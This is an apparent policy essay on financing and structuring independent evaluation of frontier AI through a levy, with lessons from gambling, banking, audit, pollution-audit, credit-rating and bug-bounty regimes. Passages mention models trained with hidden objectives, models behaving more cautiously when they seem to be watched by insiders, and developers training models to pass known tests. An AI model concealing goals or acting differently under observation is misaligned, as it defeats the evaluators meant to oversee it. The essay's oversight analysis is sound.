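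The changeover to the levy was rougher. Companies had to pay by October 1, 2025, but in late March 2026 the government was still inviting charities to bid for money from a temporary fund it had set up "rapidly", according to Civil Society's *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (2026). GambleAware, the charity that distributed much of the voluntary money, has closed. Other charities have publicly doubted whether the new system can sustain their work, and the government is dismantling NHS England, which it put in charge of treatment money, as SBC News also reported.

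It is too early to tell whether the gambling levy reduces harm or produces better research, but the transition to it shows a risk for AI evaluators. If foundations stopped giving to METR and Apollo Research when an AI levy became law, and the first grants arrived a year later, the people the fund was set up to pay might already have taken jobs at AI companies. The government would need to lend the fund money so that it could make grants before the first companies paid.

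### Bank supervisors and the threat to leave

An American bank can choose between a national charter, which puts it under a federal agency called the OCC, and a state charter, which puts it under a state supervisor and either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, the deposit insurer. The OCC and most state supervisors get their funding from fees charged to the banks they examine. A bank that dislikes its supervisor can switch charters and pay its fees to a different one.

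Before the financial crisis, a bank could also choose the Office of Thrift Supervision. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved its bank there from the OCC in March 2007. The agency's largest bank was Washington Mutual, which provided 12–15% of the agency's revenue between 2003 and 2008, according to a 2011 US Senate investigation. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress abolished the agency two years later. However, banks under other supervisors also got into deep trouble.

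*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) makes a fairer comparison by studying banks that face two supervisors without choosing between them. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a schedule set in advance by law, and both apply the same rules. Federal supervisors nevertheless lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did, and when they were in charge the banks reported more bad loans and held more capital, according to an earlier version of the paper. Banks also failed more often in states with lenient supervisors.

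The published version of the study, from 2014, attributes state supervisors' greater leniency mainly to their concern for the local economy and partly to their smaller resources. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that supervisors acted in their own interest, for instance in the hope of a job at a bank. Fees could also give state supervisors a reason to be lenient, because one that is too strict may lose a bank to the OCC, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC don't charge state banks for examinations. But the study is only weak evidence for that effect, though it is good evidence that different institutions apply identical rules differently.

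An AI developer would find it harder to leave the United States than a bank does, because it can't take its American customers with it. But if developers could choose which of several competing funds to pay into, each fund would have a reason to be more lenient than the others. A country should therefore have a single fund.

### The board that inspects auditors

After Enron's collapse, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up a similar nonprofit for AI, an "auditor of auditors". It could take away an AI auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final government approval.

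Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies, in proportion to their market value. Brokers also pay a share. The audit firms it inspects pay very little, so they can't punish it for a harsh inspection by withholding money. Thousands of companies share the fee, and none has a vote on the budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, approves the budget each year and appoints the board's five members. Only two of them may be accountants.

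The inspections seem to work. Some countries long refused to let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms, even those that audited companies listed in the United States. In 2016, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared such firms with firms in countries that allowed inspections. The firms open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. The two groups hadn't differed noticeably before inspections began. More warnings don't always mean better audits, but Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in 2020 that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings reports after inspections started, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.

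KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired people from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the regulator planned to inspect. KPMG staff could then go back over the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019, partly for this. An AI developer that hired someone from the fund could similarly learn which tests were coming and train its model to pass them.

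More recently, the PCAOB has come under pressure from the government. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the SEC. Senators dropped the provision after the Senate's adviser on procedure ruled in June that it broke the rules for budget reconciliation. In July the SEC's new chair asked the head of the PCAOB to resign. The SEC's leaders had also replaced the head of the board after the two previous changes of president. For 2026 the SEC approved a PCAOB budget of about $362 million, roughly 9% less than the year before.

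A fund that is safe from the companies that pay for it can still depend on a single official. *Independent Regulators and Financial Stability* gives an example from the early twentieth century, when some American states put previously independent bank supervisors under the governor's control. Afterwards, the banks they supervised failed less often during campaigns for governor. Failures did not fall during campaigns for other offices, or among national banks. The most likely explanation is that supervisors put off closing banks until after the vote. An official with that much control over an AI fund could likewise delay an awkward report about a popular company.

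### Protecting an AI fund from its payers

An AI levy would be more exposed to influence from its payers than any of these systems, because two or three developers would pay most of it. If one developer paid half, its share would be more than three times the share of revenue that Washington Mutual provided to its supervisor.

The best protection against this influence is a levy that doesn't expire. The FDA has to bargain for its fees every five years, whereas the PCAOB's fee continues unless Congress repeals it, and an attempt to end it in 2025 failed in the Senate. Two cases are limited evidence, but both favor a levy without an expiry date. Lawmakers can still review the levy every five years, as long as it continues to be collected during the review.

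The law should also set the rate, as it does in Britain. If lawmakers would rather set the budget first, to keep the fund's income steady, the companies will lobby whoever chooses it. The law could specify a starting budget, say $100 million, and raise it each year in line with software engineers' pay. Setting the budget first would also weaken a developer's threat to leave, because the remaining developers would make up the missing money.

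The companies shouldn't have seats on the board or a veto over grants. Britain runs its levy without either, but the levy is too new to show that this makes the grants better. Developers know things the fund needs to know, such as when a proposed test would measure a feature they are about to remove. They can submit this information in writing, and the fund can publish it. Their right to sue over diverted money should also be limited. A court should be able to decide whether the fund spent a grant on independent evaluation, but not whether it chose a good evaluation. Otherwise a developer could sue over every test it disliked.

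Several bodies should appoint the board, so that a new president or agency head can't replace all of it at once. The PCAOB's changes of leadership and the governors' influence over bank failures support this, though neither directly tests a board with several appointing bodies. A legislature might choose some members, a national science academy others, and groups representing hospitals or consumers the rest, with terms that end in different years. American lawmakers would have to draft this carefully, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that Congress had protected the PCAOB's members too strongly against dismissal.

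Publishing decisions is easy but limits industry influence less than its supporters hope. The FDA publishes minutes of its talks with industry and a list of the meetings. Outsiders know how lopsided the process is partly from these records, yet it has stayed lopsided. An AI fund should still publish every grant, its reviewers' scores, the proposals it turned down and its meetings with developers, so that someone could notice if it kept rejecting tests of one company's models.

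Some of the money for evaluation should also keep coming from taxpayers, so that the fund isn't the evaluators' only source of income. The FDA may collect fees from drug companies only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a set level, according to American Action Forum. A government that cut its spending below that level would lose the industry's money as well. Such a rule would protect public funding better than a promise to maintain spending, but it would be risky for an AI levy because developers who wanted to stop paying could lobby for a cut in the government's share.

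Evaluators could also capture the fund, and nothing above addresses that. The field is so small that almost anyone qualified to judge a grant has worked with the applicants or hopes to apply next year. One of the Italian researchers who defended the fund for drug trials had helped run it. The AI evaluation fund could limit current evaluators to a minority of its board, as the PCAOB does with accountants. It could also bring in reviewers from computer security or clinical research, and set aside some money for people who have never had a grant. I know of no good evidence that these measures work.

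Companies can also gain influence through hiring, as the KPMG case showed. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. A two-year wait would make it harder for a developer to hire someone who knows next year's tests. It would also discourage many of the people the fund most needs from joining, because they would not want to rule out a job at an AI company. The fund would probably have to pay departing staff for at least part of the wait.

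## How evaluators would be chosen, paid and given access

Even a fund that no company controls has to decide who tests which model, how much to pay them and how to get them access from the developer. The best evidence on choosing and paying evaluators comes from a field experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, sample the air and water, and report the results to the state regulator. A proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000 rupees ($800), but factories reported paying about 24,000 on average, so many auditors can't have taken all the samples.

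Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these terms. Their sample was all 473 factories that had to submit such audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. In 2009 and 2010, about half of them, chosen at random, had audits under new rules:

1. The researchers picked each factory's auditor by lot.
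2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, engineers also re-checked some of the factories still under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in chimney smoke, they reported 73% of readings in a narrow band just below the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that band and 59% above the limit.

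Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. They were still not fully honest, placing 39% of the smoke readings just below the limit, where the engineers found 14%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the factories that hadn't chosen or paid them, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people.

The factories' emissions also fell, by 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which threatened to close a factory or cut off its utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. Factories seem to have cleaned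 up only where an honest report would bring a penalty. The average effect is also uncertain, because a few extremely dirty factories under the old system contribute a lot to it. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the estimate by between a third and almost a half.

It is hard to tell which of the four changes mattered most, because the same factories got all of them and there were too few factories to test each one separately. Some would probably have failed on their own. An auditor whom nobody re-checks can take a higher fee without reporting more accurately, and re-checks help less if factories can still reward a lenient auditor with more work. The best clue is that reported pollution under the new rules fell during 2009, then jumped at the start of 2010, when bonuses for accuracy began. But no group had the other three changes without the bonuses that year, so something else could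 have caused the jump. An AI fund that copied only the central pool would therefore be relying on one part of a package that worked as a whole.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. Gujarat adopted it statewide in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random so that officials can't favor particular factories, and each factory pays a fixed price.

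### What carries over to AI

Letting AI developers choose their own evaluators creates the same conflict of interest, and a fund could remove it in the same way. The fund could also pay a second team to repeat one test in five. Developers would have to keep the tested version of the model available, because re-checking an updated model would show little about the first team's work.

Accuracy pay, a bonus for results that match a second team's, is harder to copy from pollution testing. Engineers who sample the same chimney properly should get about the same number, and the law defines which number is too high. But two good teams can disagree about whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, because one is better at drawing out the model's abilities, and mostly no law defines how much help is too much. If the first team found a flaw that the second missed, the bonus would penalize the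 better team. Evaluators would learn to run standard tests and skip unusual ones. Accuracy pay makes sense for narrow results, such as how often a model answered a fixed set of dangerous questions, but not for a judgment about overall risk.

Duflo and colleagues mention another way to check inspectors, which the economist David Rahman proposed in theory. Whoever pays the inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. That would be awkward in a factory but fairly easy with AI, because researchers can train a model to have a known fault and give it to evaluators without disclosing the fault. The fund could use these tests to decide whom to hire.

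A flat fee per report would also work badly. METR used about $400,000 of credits in six days at OpenAI, and nobody could have predicted that figure from the number of questions. The fund should agree on daily rates in advance and cover actual computing costs, and neither payment should depend on what the evaluators find.

Random assignment needs adjusting too. Evaluators specialize, so the fund would have to draw lots among the teams qualified for a particular risk. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but if only two teams can test a model for biological risks, a lottery between them would achieve little. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when a complicated client takes time to understand. Two or three years at one AI company would seem reasonable, after which the fund should move the team elsewhere.

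### A clearinghouse for AI auditors

The closest American plan is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh. It proposes that Congress create a clearinghouse, under federal oversight, to accredit auditing firms that meet minimum standards. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the auditors, including new firms. The clearinghouse, not the developer, would choose the accredited firm for each audit.

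Garcia and Siegel Singh want private firms to do the auditing partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have, in their view, weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. This worry is fair, but it also applies to their clearinghouse, since a president who can pressure an agency could also pressure a body the government directly oversees. Random selection by software, as in Gujarat, would at least leave officials with fewer decisions to influence.

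The opt-in fee is the plan's weakest part. A developer with something to hide can stay out, and one that dislikes its first audit may be able to leave. Voluntary membership might still work if hospitals and government departments refused to buy unaudited models. A levy avoids the problem because every covered developer has to pay. A levy alone doesn't provide a neutral way to choose auditors, but the clearinghouse does, so the two ideas complement each other well.

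Anthropic, a likely payer of the levy, supports something similar. Its policy framework calls for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against developers seeking out lenient auditors, according to fathomai's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

Accreditation can shut out new evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie would require assessors to have a record of red-teaming and strong internal security, and to use approved methods that can change with the technology. They also want a second person to check important decisions, which is known as the "four-eyes principle". These requirements are sensible, but a new team can't build a record of red-teaming until somebody hires it. The fund could let newcomers qualify by finding planted faults instead.

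### The credit-rating board that never opened

Congress has tried neutral assignment in finance. Credit rating agencies judge how likely the seller of a bond is to repay investors. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but since the 1970s the sellers have paid, which gives agencies a reason to rate too generously. The SEC's *Statement on the Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M* says that ratings understated the risks of complex securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

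The problem was worst for structured products, which banks build from bundles of mortgages or other loans. Brookings' *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete* explains that only a few companies issued these products, so each had a lot of power over the agencies. It adds that the products were so complicated that outsiders struggled to spot an inflated rating. Frontier AI also has only a few developers, each with a lot of power over evaluators, and its models are so complicated that outsiders would struggle to spot an inflated evaluation.

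In May 2010 the US Senate voted to create a Credit Rating Agency Board. The board, rather than the seller, would have picked which qualified agency gave a structured product its first rating. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, instead gave the SEC two years to study the idea. The SEC was then to set up the board or a better alternative, but only "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", according to its *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011).

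The SEC estimated in its request for comments that the three largest agencies had issued about 94% of the outstanding ratings on these products. DBRS, a rival with about 3%, objected that centralized hiring was neither necessary nor appropriate, even though it might have expected to gain from the board.

In a study finished in December 2012, the SEC compared the board with two alternatives and recommended a roundtable to discuss all three, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick. The SEC also warned that sellers could still buy additional ratings from agencies they liked, that some agencies might not join and that the market might not change. In June 2023, sellers were still paying for ratings, and a rule to address the conflict was only on the SEC's agenda.

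Nobody tried assignment, so this history isn't evidence that it fails. It mostly shows that assignment can go untried when a legislature leaves the decision to an agency. A levy law should itself state that the fund assigns evaluators, and give a starting date.

The SEC's worry about additional ratings would also apply to AI. A developer that disliked the fund's report could pay for a more favorable one and advertise it. Banning such reports would be excessive, but the law could require the developer to publish the fund's report beside any it had paid for.

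GAO, which audits government programs for Congress, drew up seven criteria for judging ways of paying rating agencies: independence, accountability, competition, transparency, feasibility, market acceptance and oversight. An assigned system does well on independence, and its use in Gujarat shows that it can be feasible. It does less well on competition, because an auditor who gets work by lot doesn't have to win customers with better work. The fund could address this by giving more assignments to teams whose results hold up when others re-check them.

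### What different kinds of access allow

A well-chosen, well-paid evaluator can still do very little if the developer refuses to cooperate. The four kinds of access that Brundage and colleagues describe let evaluators answer different questions:

| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Will the model help a customer write malware? | Black-box: send queries and read answers |
| Does its written reasoning mention that it suspects a test? | Gray-box: also read the chain of thought |
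| Does it have a goal that its answers don't reveal? | White-box: inspect weights and internal activity |
| Did the company follow its safety plan before launch? | Outside-the-box: see logs and documents, talk to staff |

Anyone can buy some black-box access to a model on sale. Other kinds of access usually require the developer's consent. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send queries, failed. This is the result one would expect, but four teams are too few to measure how much the extra access helped.

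Evaluators may need more than documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that they mainly need access to people (Krywko, 2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Chiodo exaggerates a little, since METR learned a great deal from 1,300 transcripts. But METR had powerful AI models to read them, and an evaluator without such help could receive more files than it can read.

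### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier AI companies. Anthropic then announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would get access like that of employees. It compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

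OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) explains that each assessor works within an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

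These agreements are a big improvement on six days of visits, but the comparison with bank examiners is too generous. An examiner enters a bank under a legal power and stays even if the bank objects. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, and a future chief executive could let the agreement lapse. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported continuing doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

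Chiodo also expects embedded auditors with a desk and a badge to go to staff drinks, make friends and find it harder to criticize the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Moving teams every few years would help, but each new team would have to learn how the company works.

Krywko's sources also disagree with Amodei about redaction. Amodei wants Anthropic to be able to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Edwards expects redaction to become a political and commercial question anyway. The obvious answer is to let someone other than the developer decide. A developer could request a redaction from an official at the fund, who would rule within, say, 30 days and publish the number of requests and the reason for each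 decision.

Models may behave differently for insiders. Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but answers to apparent AI company employees tended to be more cautious. Some older models showed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones do not. An evaluator with a staff account might therefore see a slightly better-behaved model than the public does. Embedded teams should also test through ordinary customer accounts not linked to them.

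Chiodo would go further and sample the model's behavior when it has no cue that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real conversations won't reveal new problems before they happen. Evaluators probably need both methods, which is another reason access has to include logs. Access alone is not enough, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues.

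### Researchers without an invitation

Most outside researchers have no special access. They use ordinary accounts, and the terms of service often forbid the attacks that red-teaming involves. A developer can close a researcher's account and might threaten to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to take legal action against researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research that follows set rules for disclosing flaws.

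Researchers need platforms to promise both not to sue them and not to ban their accounts, because a researcher who is safe from lawsuits still can't test a model after losing the account. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt AI safety researchers from a law against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the main obstacles were the platforms' own rules and account bans, rather than that law.

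Criminals could pretend to be researchers, so the fund could register people who want the safe harbor and require them to report dangerous flaws privately first. Registration should be easy, because a graduate student with one good idea may not belong to any accredited firm. A safe harbor would cost the fund almost nothing and bring in people it would never have thought to hire. But it only protects people who use the access they already have, and can't give anyone the weights or the minutes of a safety meeting.

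### State laws and the White House deadline

Governments have started writing rules for auditors before deciding how to fund them. California's AB 1405, the companion law to SB 813, sets independence, transparency and integrity standards for the auditors it registers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Illinois went further in July by requiring annual independent audits of major frontier developers. Johnson reported that dozens of countries also want mandatory AI audits, though lawmakers are still learning about auditors' work.

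At the federal level, the six companies that promised the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 also agreed to form internal safety teams, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The minimum standards for their internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies hire the auditors themselves.

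None of these arrangements combines neutral choice with a legal right to enter:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | What gives the evaluator access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | The agreement |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI and the assessors, by agreement | The agreement, within a set scope |
| White House commitments | Each company | A voluntary commitment |
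| US House bill | Each company | A legal right |
| Proposed clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | The developer's decision to opt in |

In Gujarat, the law requires the audit and software chooses the auditor. An AI law could combine the House bill's right of access with the clearinghouse's assignment of auditors, and use the levy to fund both.

### A duty to admit evaluators

Without a duty to give evaluators access, AI developers could pay the levy and still keep evaluators out. The EU's savings tax similarly let people with secret accounts pay to stay anonymous, and most of them did not choose disclosure, even though the price was much higher than the levy would be.

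A developer's duty to give evaluators access should depend on how powerful its models are, rather than on whether it pays the levy. A developer that published its weights would owe no levy, but evaluators would still need its private records and early access to its next model. Linking access to payment could also let a developer that challenged the levy in court keep evaluators out until the case ended. Such disputes can be long, as Meta and TikTok have fought over their EU supervision fees for years.

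Developers could reasonably object that each extra person with access to the weights raises the risk of theft, and that a company can't host twenty teams at once. The law could address this by giving deeper access to fewer evaluators. Every accredited evaluator would get an account with high usage limits and protection from suspension. Only teams assigned by the fund would get white-box access, and they would work on the developer's machines so that no copy of the weights left the building. One team at a time would review internal documents and interview staff.

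American courts might also require that developers be able to challenge evaluators' demands for access. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* that hotels must have a chance to challenge a demand for their guest records before a neutral decision-maker, except in an emergency or similar circumstances. An AI developer could probably claim the same right against evaluators acting for the government. A quick hearing would satisfy this requirement, but if appeals took a year, many models would be replaced before they ended.

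The fine for refusing access has to be larger than the sales a developer might lose through a bad report. Otherwise a developer that expected a bad report could refuse access and pay the fine. A fine of $1 million would be too small to matter to a developer with $10 billion in revenue.

### Whether there are enough evaluators

In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the experiment than it could use, because the fee was high for that market and the state already had certified teams. AI has no similar pool of evaluators, and NTIA's *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024) reported warnings from commenters that too few people could evaluate AI systems. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, concluded that California would still need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. The report's list of contributors shows how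 quickly people in this field change jobs. By publication, one of its writers had gone to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

The new arrangements will give the same evaluators more work. METR listed at least 23 technical staff in late 2026, so sending six people to Anthropic could occupy up to about a quarter of them. METR also works inside OpenAI. Six companies need auditors by the end of December, and Illinois wants an audit every year.

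Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. That standard seems too strict, since accountants can usefully audit a factory they couldn't run. But even a looser standard would require engineers who understand how companies train large models, and most of those engineers work for the companies.

A levy of $100 million could in principle pay for 200 more evaluators at $500,000 each. If only 60 could be hired in the first year, they would cost $30 million, and the other $70 million would either raise the pay of people already doing the work or sit in the fund's account. Some increase in pay would help evaluation organizations compete with AI companies for staff, but paying much more for the same tests would waste money.

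The fund could collect the full $100 million from the start, spend perhaps a third of it in the first year and put most of the rest in reserve. The early spending should go toward increasing the number of evaluators. NTIA favored federal money for education, and the fund could pay for fellowships that let biologists, security researchers and people who run clinical trials spend a year with an evaluation team. It could also pay for shared computers and secure rooms, so that new groups can work with sensitive models without first building their own.

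AI can also do part of the work, as it did for METR at OpenAI. A fund with its own computing budget could have a competitor's model analyze the transcripts too, so that evaluators wouldn't rely only on a model from the company under investigation. That would require a clause in the access law, because developers won't readily let a rival's model read their internal records.

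## What bug bounties show about paying for findings

If the fund can hire only 60 new evaluators in its first year, it could also offer rewards to people it hasn't hired. Under a bug bounty, anyone can look for flaws, but only those who report a valid one get paid. Software companies have run bounties for many years, and there is good evidence on what they cost and how people respond to higher rewards.

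### How a bounty runs

Google has separate bounties for Chrome, Android, open-source software and other products. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, describe the usual steps:

1. Google publishes the scope, meaning the products that people may attack, and a table of maximum rewards. The reward depends on what an attacker could do with the flaw and how sensitive the product is.
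2. An outside researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately, with instructions for reproducing it.
3. A Google security engineer tries to reproduce the flaw and judges how serious it is. This can take a couple of weeks.
4. If the engineer accepts the report, the team responsible for the product gets a repair request. A panel sets the reward, usually within two or three weeks, and can add a bonus for a very good report.
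5. The product team repairs the flaw and a security engineer checks the repair.

Most reports never lead to a repair request. Some describe a product working as intended, and others repeat a flaw that Google already knows about. Usually only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, so more people will go unpaid if a company repairs flaws slowly.

Many companies run their bounties through HackerOne, a platform that recruits researchers and handles their reports. Its bounties can be public or by invitation. Public ones attract 3.5 times as many researchers but roughly ten times as many invalid reports, according to *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021). In the latest count the paper cites, 79% of programs were by invitation.

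Most of the researchers work part-time, and 27% are full-time students. The top 7% submit nearly 40% of the valid reports. Both money and legal protection matter to them. In a survey of 1,698 of HackerOne's top researchers, almost a quarter had not reported a flaw they found because the company had no policy for reporting flaws and they feared legal trouble.

### Whether bounties are cheaper than staff

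*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) is the best-known comparison of bug bounties with hired staff. It covers the bounties for two web browsers, Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox. Over three years, Google paid about $580,000 for 501 Chrome bounties and Mozilla paid about $570,000, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vulnerability Rewards Programs Pay Greater Economic Rewards than Hiring Full-Time Researchers* (2013).

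Google therefore spent about $193,000 a year on 167 rewards, or nearly $1,160 each. A security engineer who cost $200,000 a year would have had to find more than 170 flaws a year to match that cost per flaw. SecurityWeek reported that the study found bounties to be between two and hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring experts to find flaws.

Thomas Walshe and Andrew Simpson studied public programs on HackerOne and Bugcrowd. According to Sridhar and Ng's summary of their results, the average program cost $85,000 a year, less than the cost of two software engineers in Britain, and uncovered 156 distinct flaws. That figure excludes the platform's subscription and the staff who manage the program and sort through the reports.

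Bounties also look cheap because Google pays nothing to a researcher who searches for a month and finds no bugs. An AI evaluation fund would often want to know that a skilled tester had searched that long and found nothing. An ordinary bounty doesn't pay for that information, and the tester has no reason to write it down, so the fund would still need to pay some people for their time.

### When the easy flaws run out

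The first researchers to join a new bug bounty program find the many easy flaws. After that, finding another can take hours of mapping a company's network. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart and colleagues (2016) used HackerOne's public data to study how researchers respond. They found that new programs draw reports away from older ones, and that the number of flaws discovered grows more than in proportion to the number of researchers. The second finding fits the idea that people with different skills notice different flaws.

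Sridhar and Ng confirmed that older bug bounty programs receive fewer valid reports. They estimate that a program receives 2.56 fewer a month than an otherwise similar program that is 20 months younger. This is a large difference, because the median program receives only four a month. A company can slow the decline by letting researchers attack more of its software or by paying more.

Sridhar and Ng did not find that new programs take reports from old ones. They argued that Maillart and colleagues might have confused cause and effect, because companies may start programs when they see existing ones receiving many reports. This criticism seems weak to me. If companies did that, new programs would tend to appear when reports were plentiful, which would hide a loss to older programs rather than create the appearance of one. Sridhar and Ng's estimates also suggest a loss, but they are too imprecise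 to settle the question.

### What higher rewards buy

Sridhar and Ng estimate that a 10% higher reward brings the median bug bounty program about 1% to 2% more valid reports, which is a price elasticity of supply between 0.1 and 0.2. They used records from HackerOne, where Ng worked, that cover more than 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020.

Their method relates the number of valid reports a program receives in a month to its average reward, its age, the company's size and several other factors. In the version that compares each program with itself over time, monthly reports rise by 0.678 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the reward. At four reports a month, the elasticity is 0.678 ÷ 4, or about 0.17.

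Doubling the reward multiplies the number of valid reports by 2 raised to the power of the elasticity, so an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 means 7% to 15% more reports. Suppose a program pays $500 each for 100 valid reports a year. If it doubled the reward to $1,000, it would get 107 to 115 reports, and its annual bill would rise from $50,000 to between $107,000 and $115,000. Each extra report would cost roughly $4,300 to $8,100, because the program would also pay twice as much for the 100 reports it would have received anyway.

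Sridhar and Ng conclude that researchers care a lot about experience, reputation and helping others. They think they probably underestimated the elasticity, because their data didn't show how severe each flaw was. Severe flaws earn more and are harder to find, so a program can have high average rewards and few reports even if high rewards attract researchers. Sridhar and Ng corrected for reverse causation in some of the other factors, but not in the reward itself.

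HackerOne's managers have said that newcomers care least about the size of the reward and the best researchers care most. If so, a higher reward could greatly improve the quality of reports while adding little to their number. Google raised its rewards in July 2024, which gave Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, a chance to check this.

Google raised the maximum reward for its most sensitive services from $31,337 to $101,010 and barely changed rewards for its least important products. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it, counting each distinct flaw once. They ended the comparison at the end of 2024 partly because AI tools became common among researchers in 2025.

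| Flaws reported | Per month before | Per month after | Average reward before | Average reward after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Exceptionally good reports | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

The overall elasticity is close to Sridhar and Ng's, although the data and method are quite different. The elasticity was much higher for exceptionally good reports. It was highest, at 7.24, for reports of flaws in "Tier 0", the services where an attack could have a global effect. Google received about six of these reports in the 18 months before the increase and about 20 in the six months after.

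The exact figure of 7.24 is unreliable because it comes from about 26 flaws, and its 95% interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4. Google also redrew its reward categories when it raised the rewards, so some of the rise in Tier 0 may come from the new categories. The average reward is also a poor measure of price because it depends on what people happen to find. In the two Google programs that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, the average reward rose by 76% even though Google had not raised the posted rewards.

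The result also depends on how quality is defined. The elasticity for severe flaws was only 0.24, barely higher than for all flaws. The share of reported flaws that were in Google's ordinary applications fell by about half. The money seems to have moved people toward the most sensitive services and encouraged better reports, without making reports of severe flaws much more common.

After the increase in rewards, the number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a few of them were unusually productive, and researchers who already took part found more of the valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that many people report flaws they happen to notice while using Google's products, and that a bigger reward won't make them notice more. Professionals choose where to spend their working hours, so they respond to higher rewards.

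Google's monthly payments for these flaws rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, while the monthly number of flaws rose by 13. That is about $11,500 for each additional flaw, a reasonable price if a few of them are among the most dangerous but a poor one if they are minor. A fund with a limited budget should therefore raise its largest rewards and keep the small ones unchanged.

### Whether attackers would have found the same flaws

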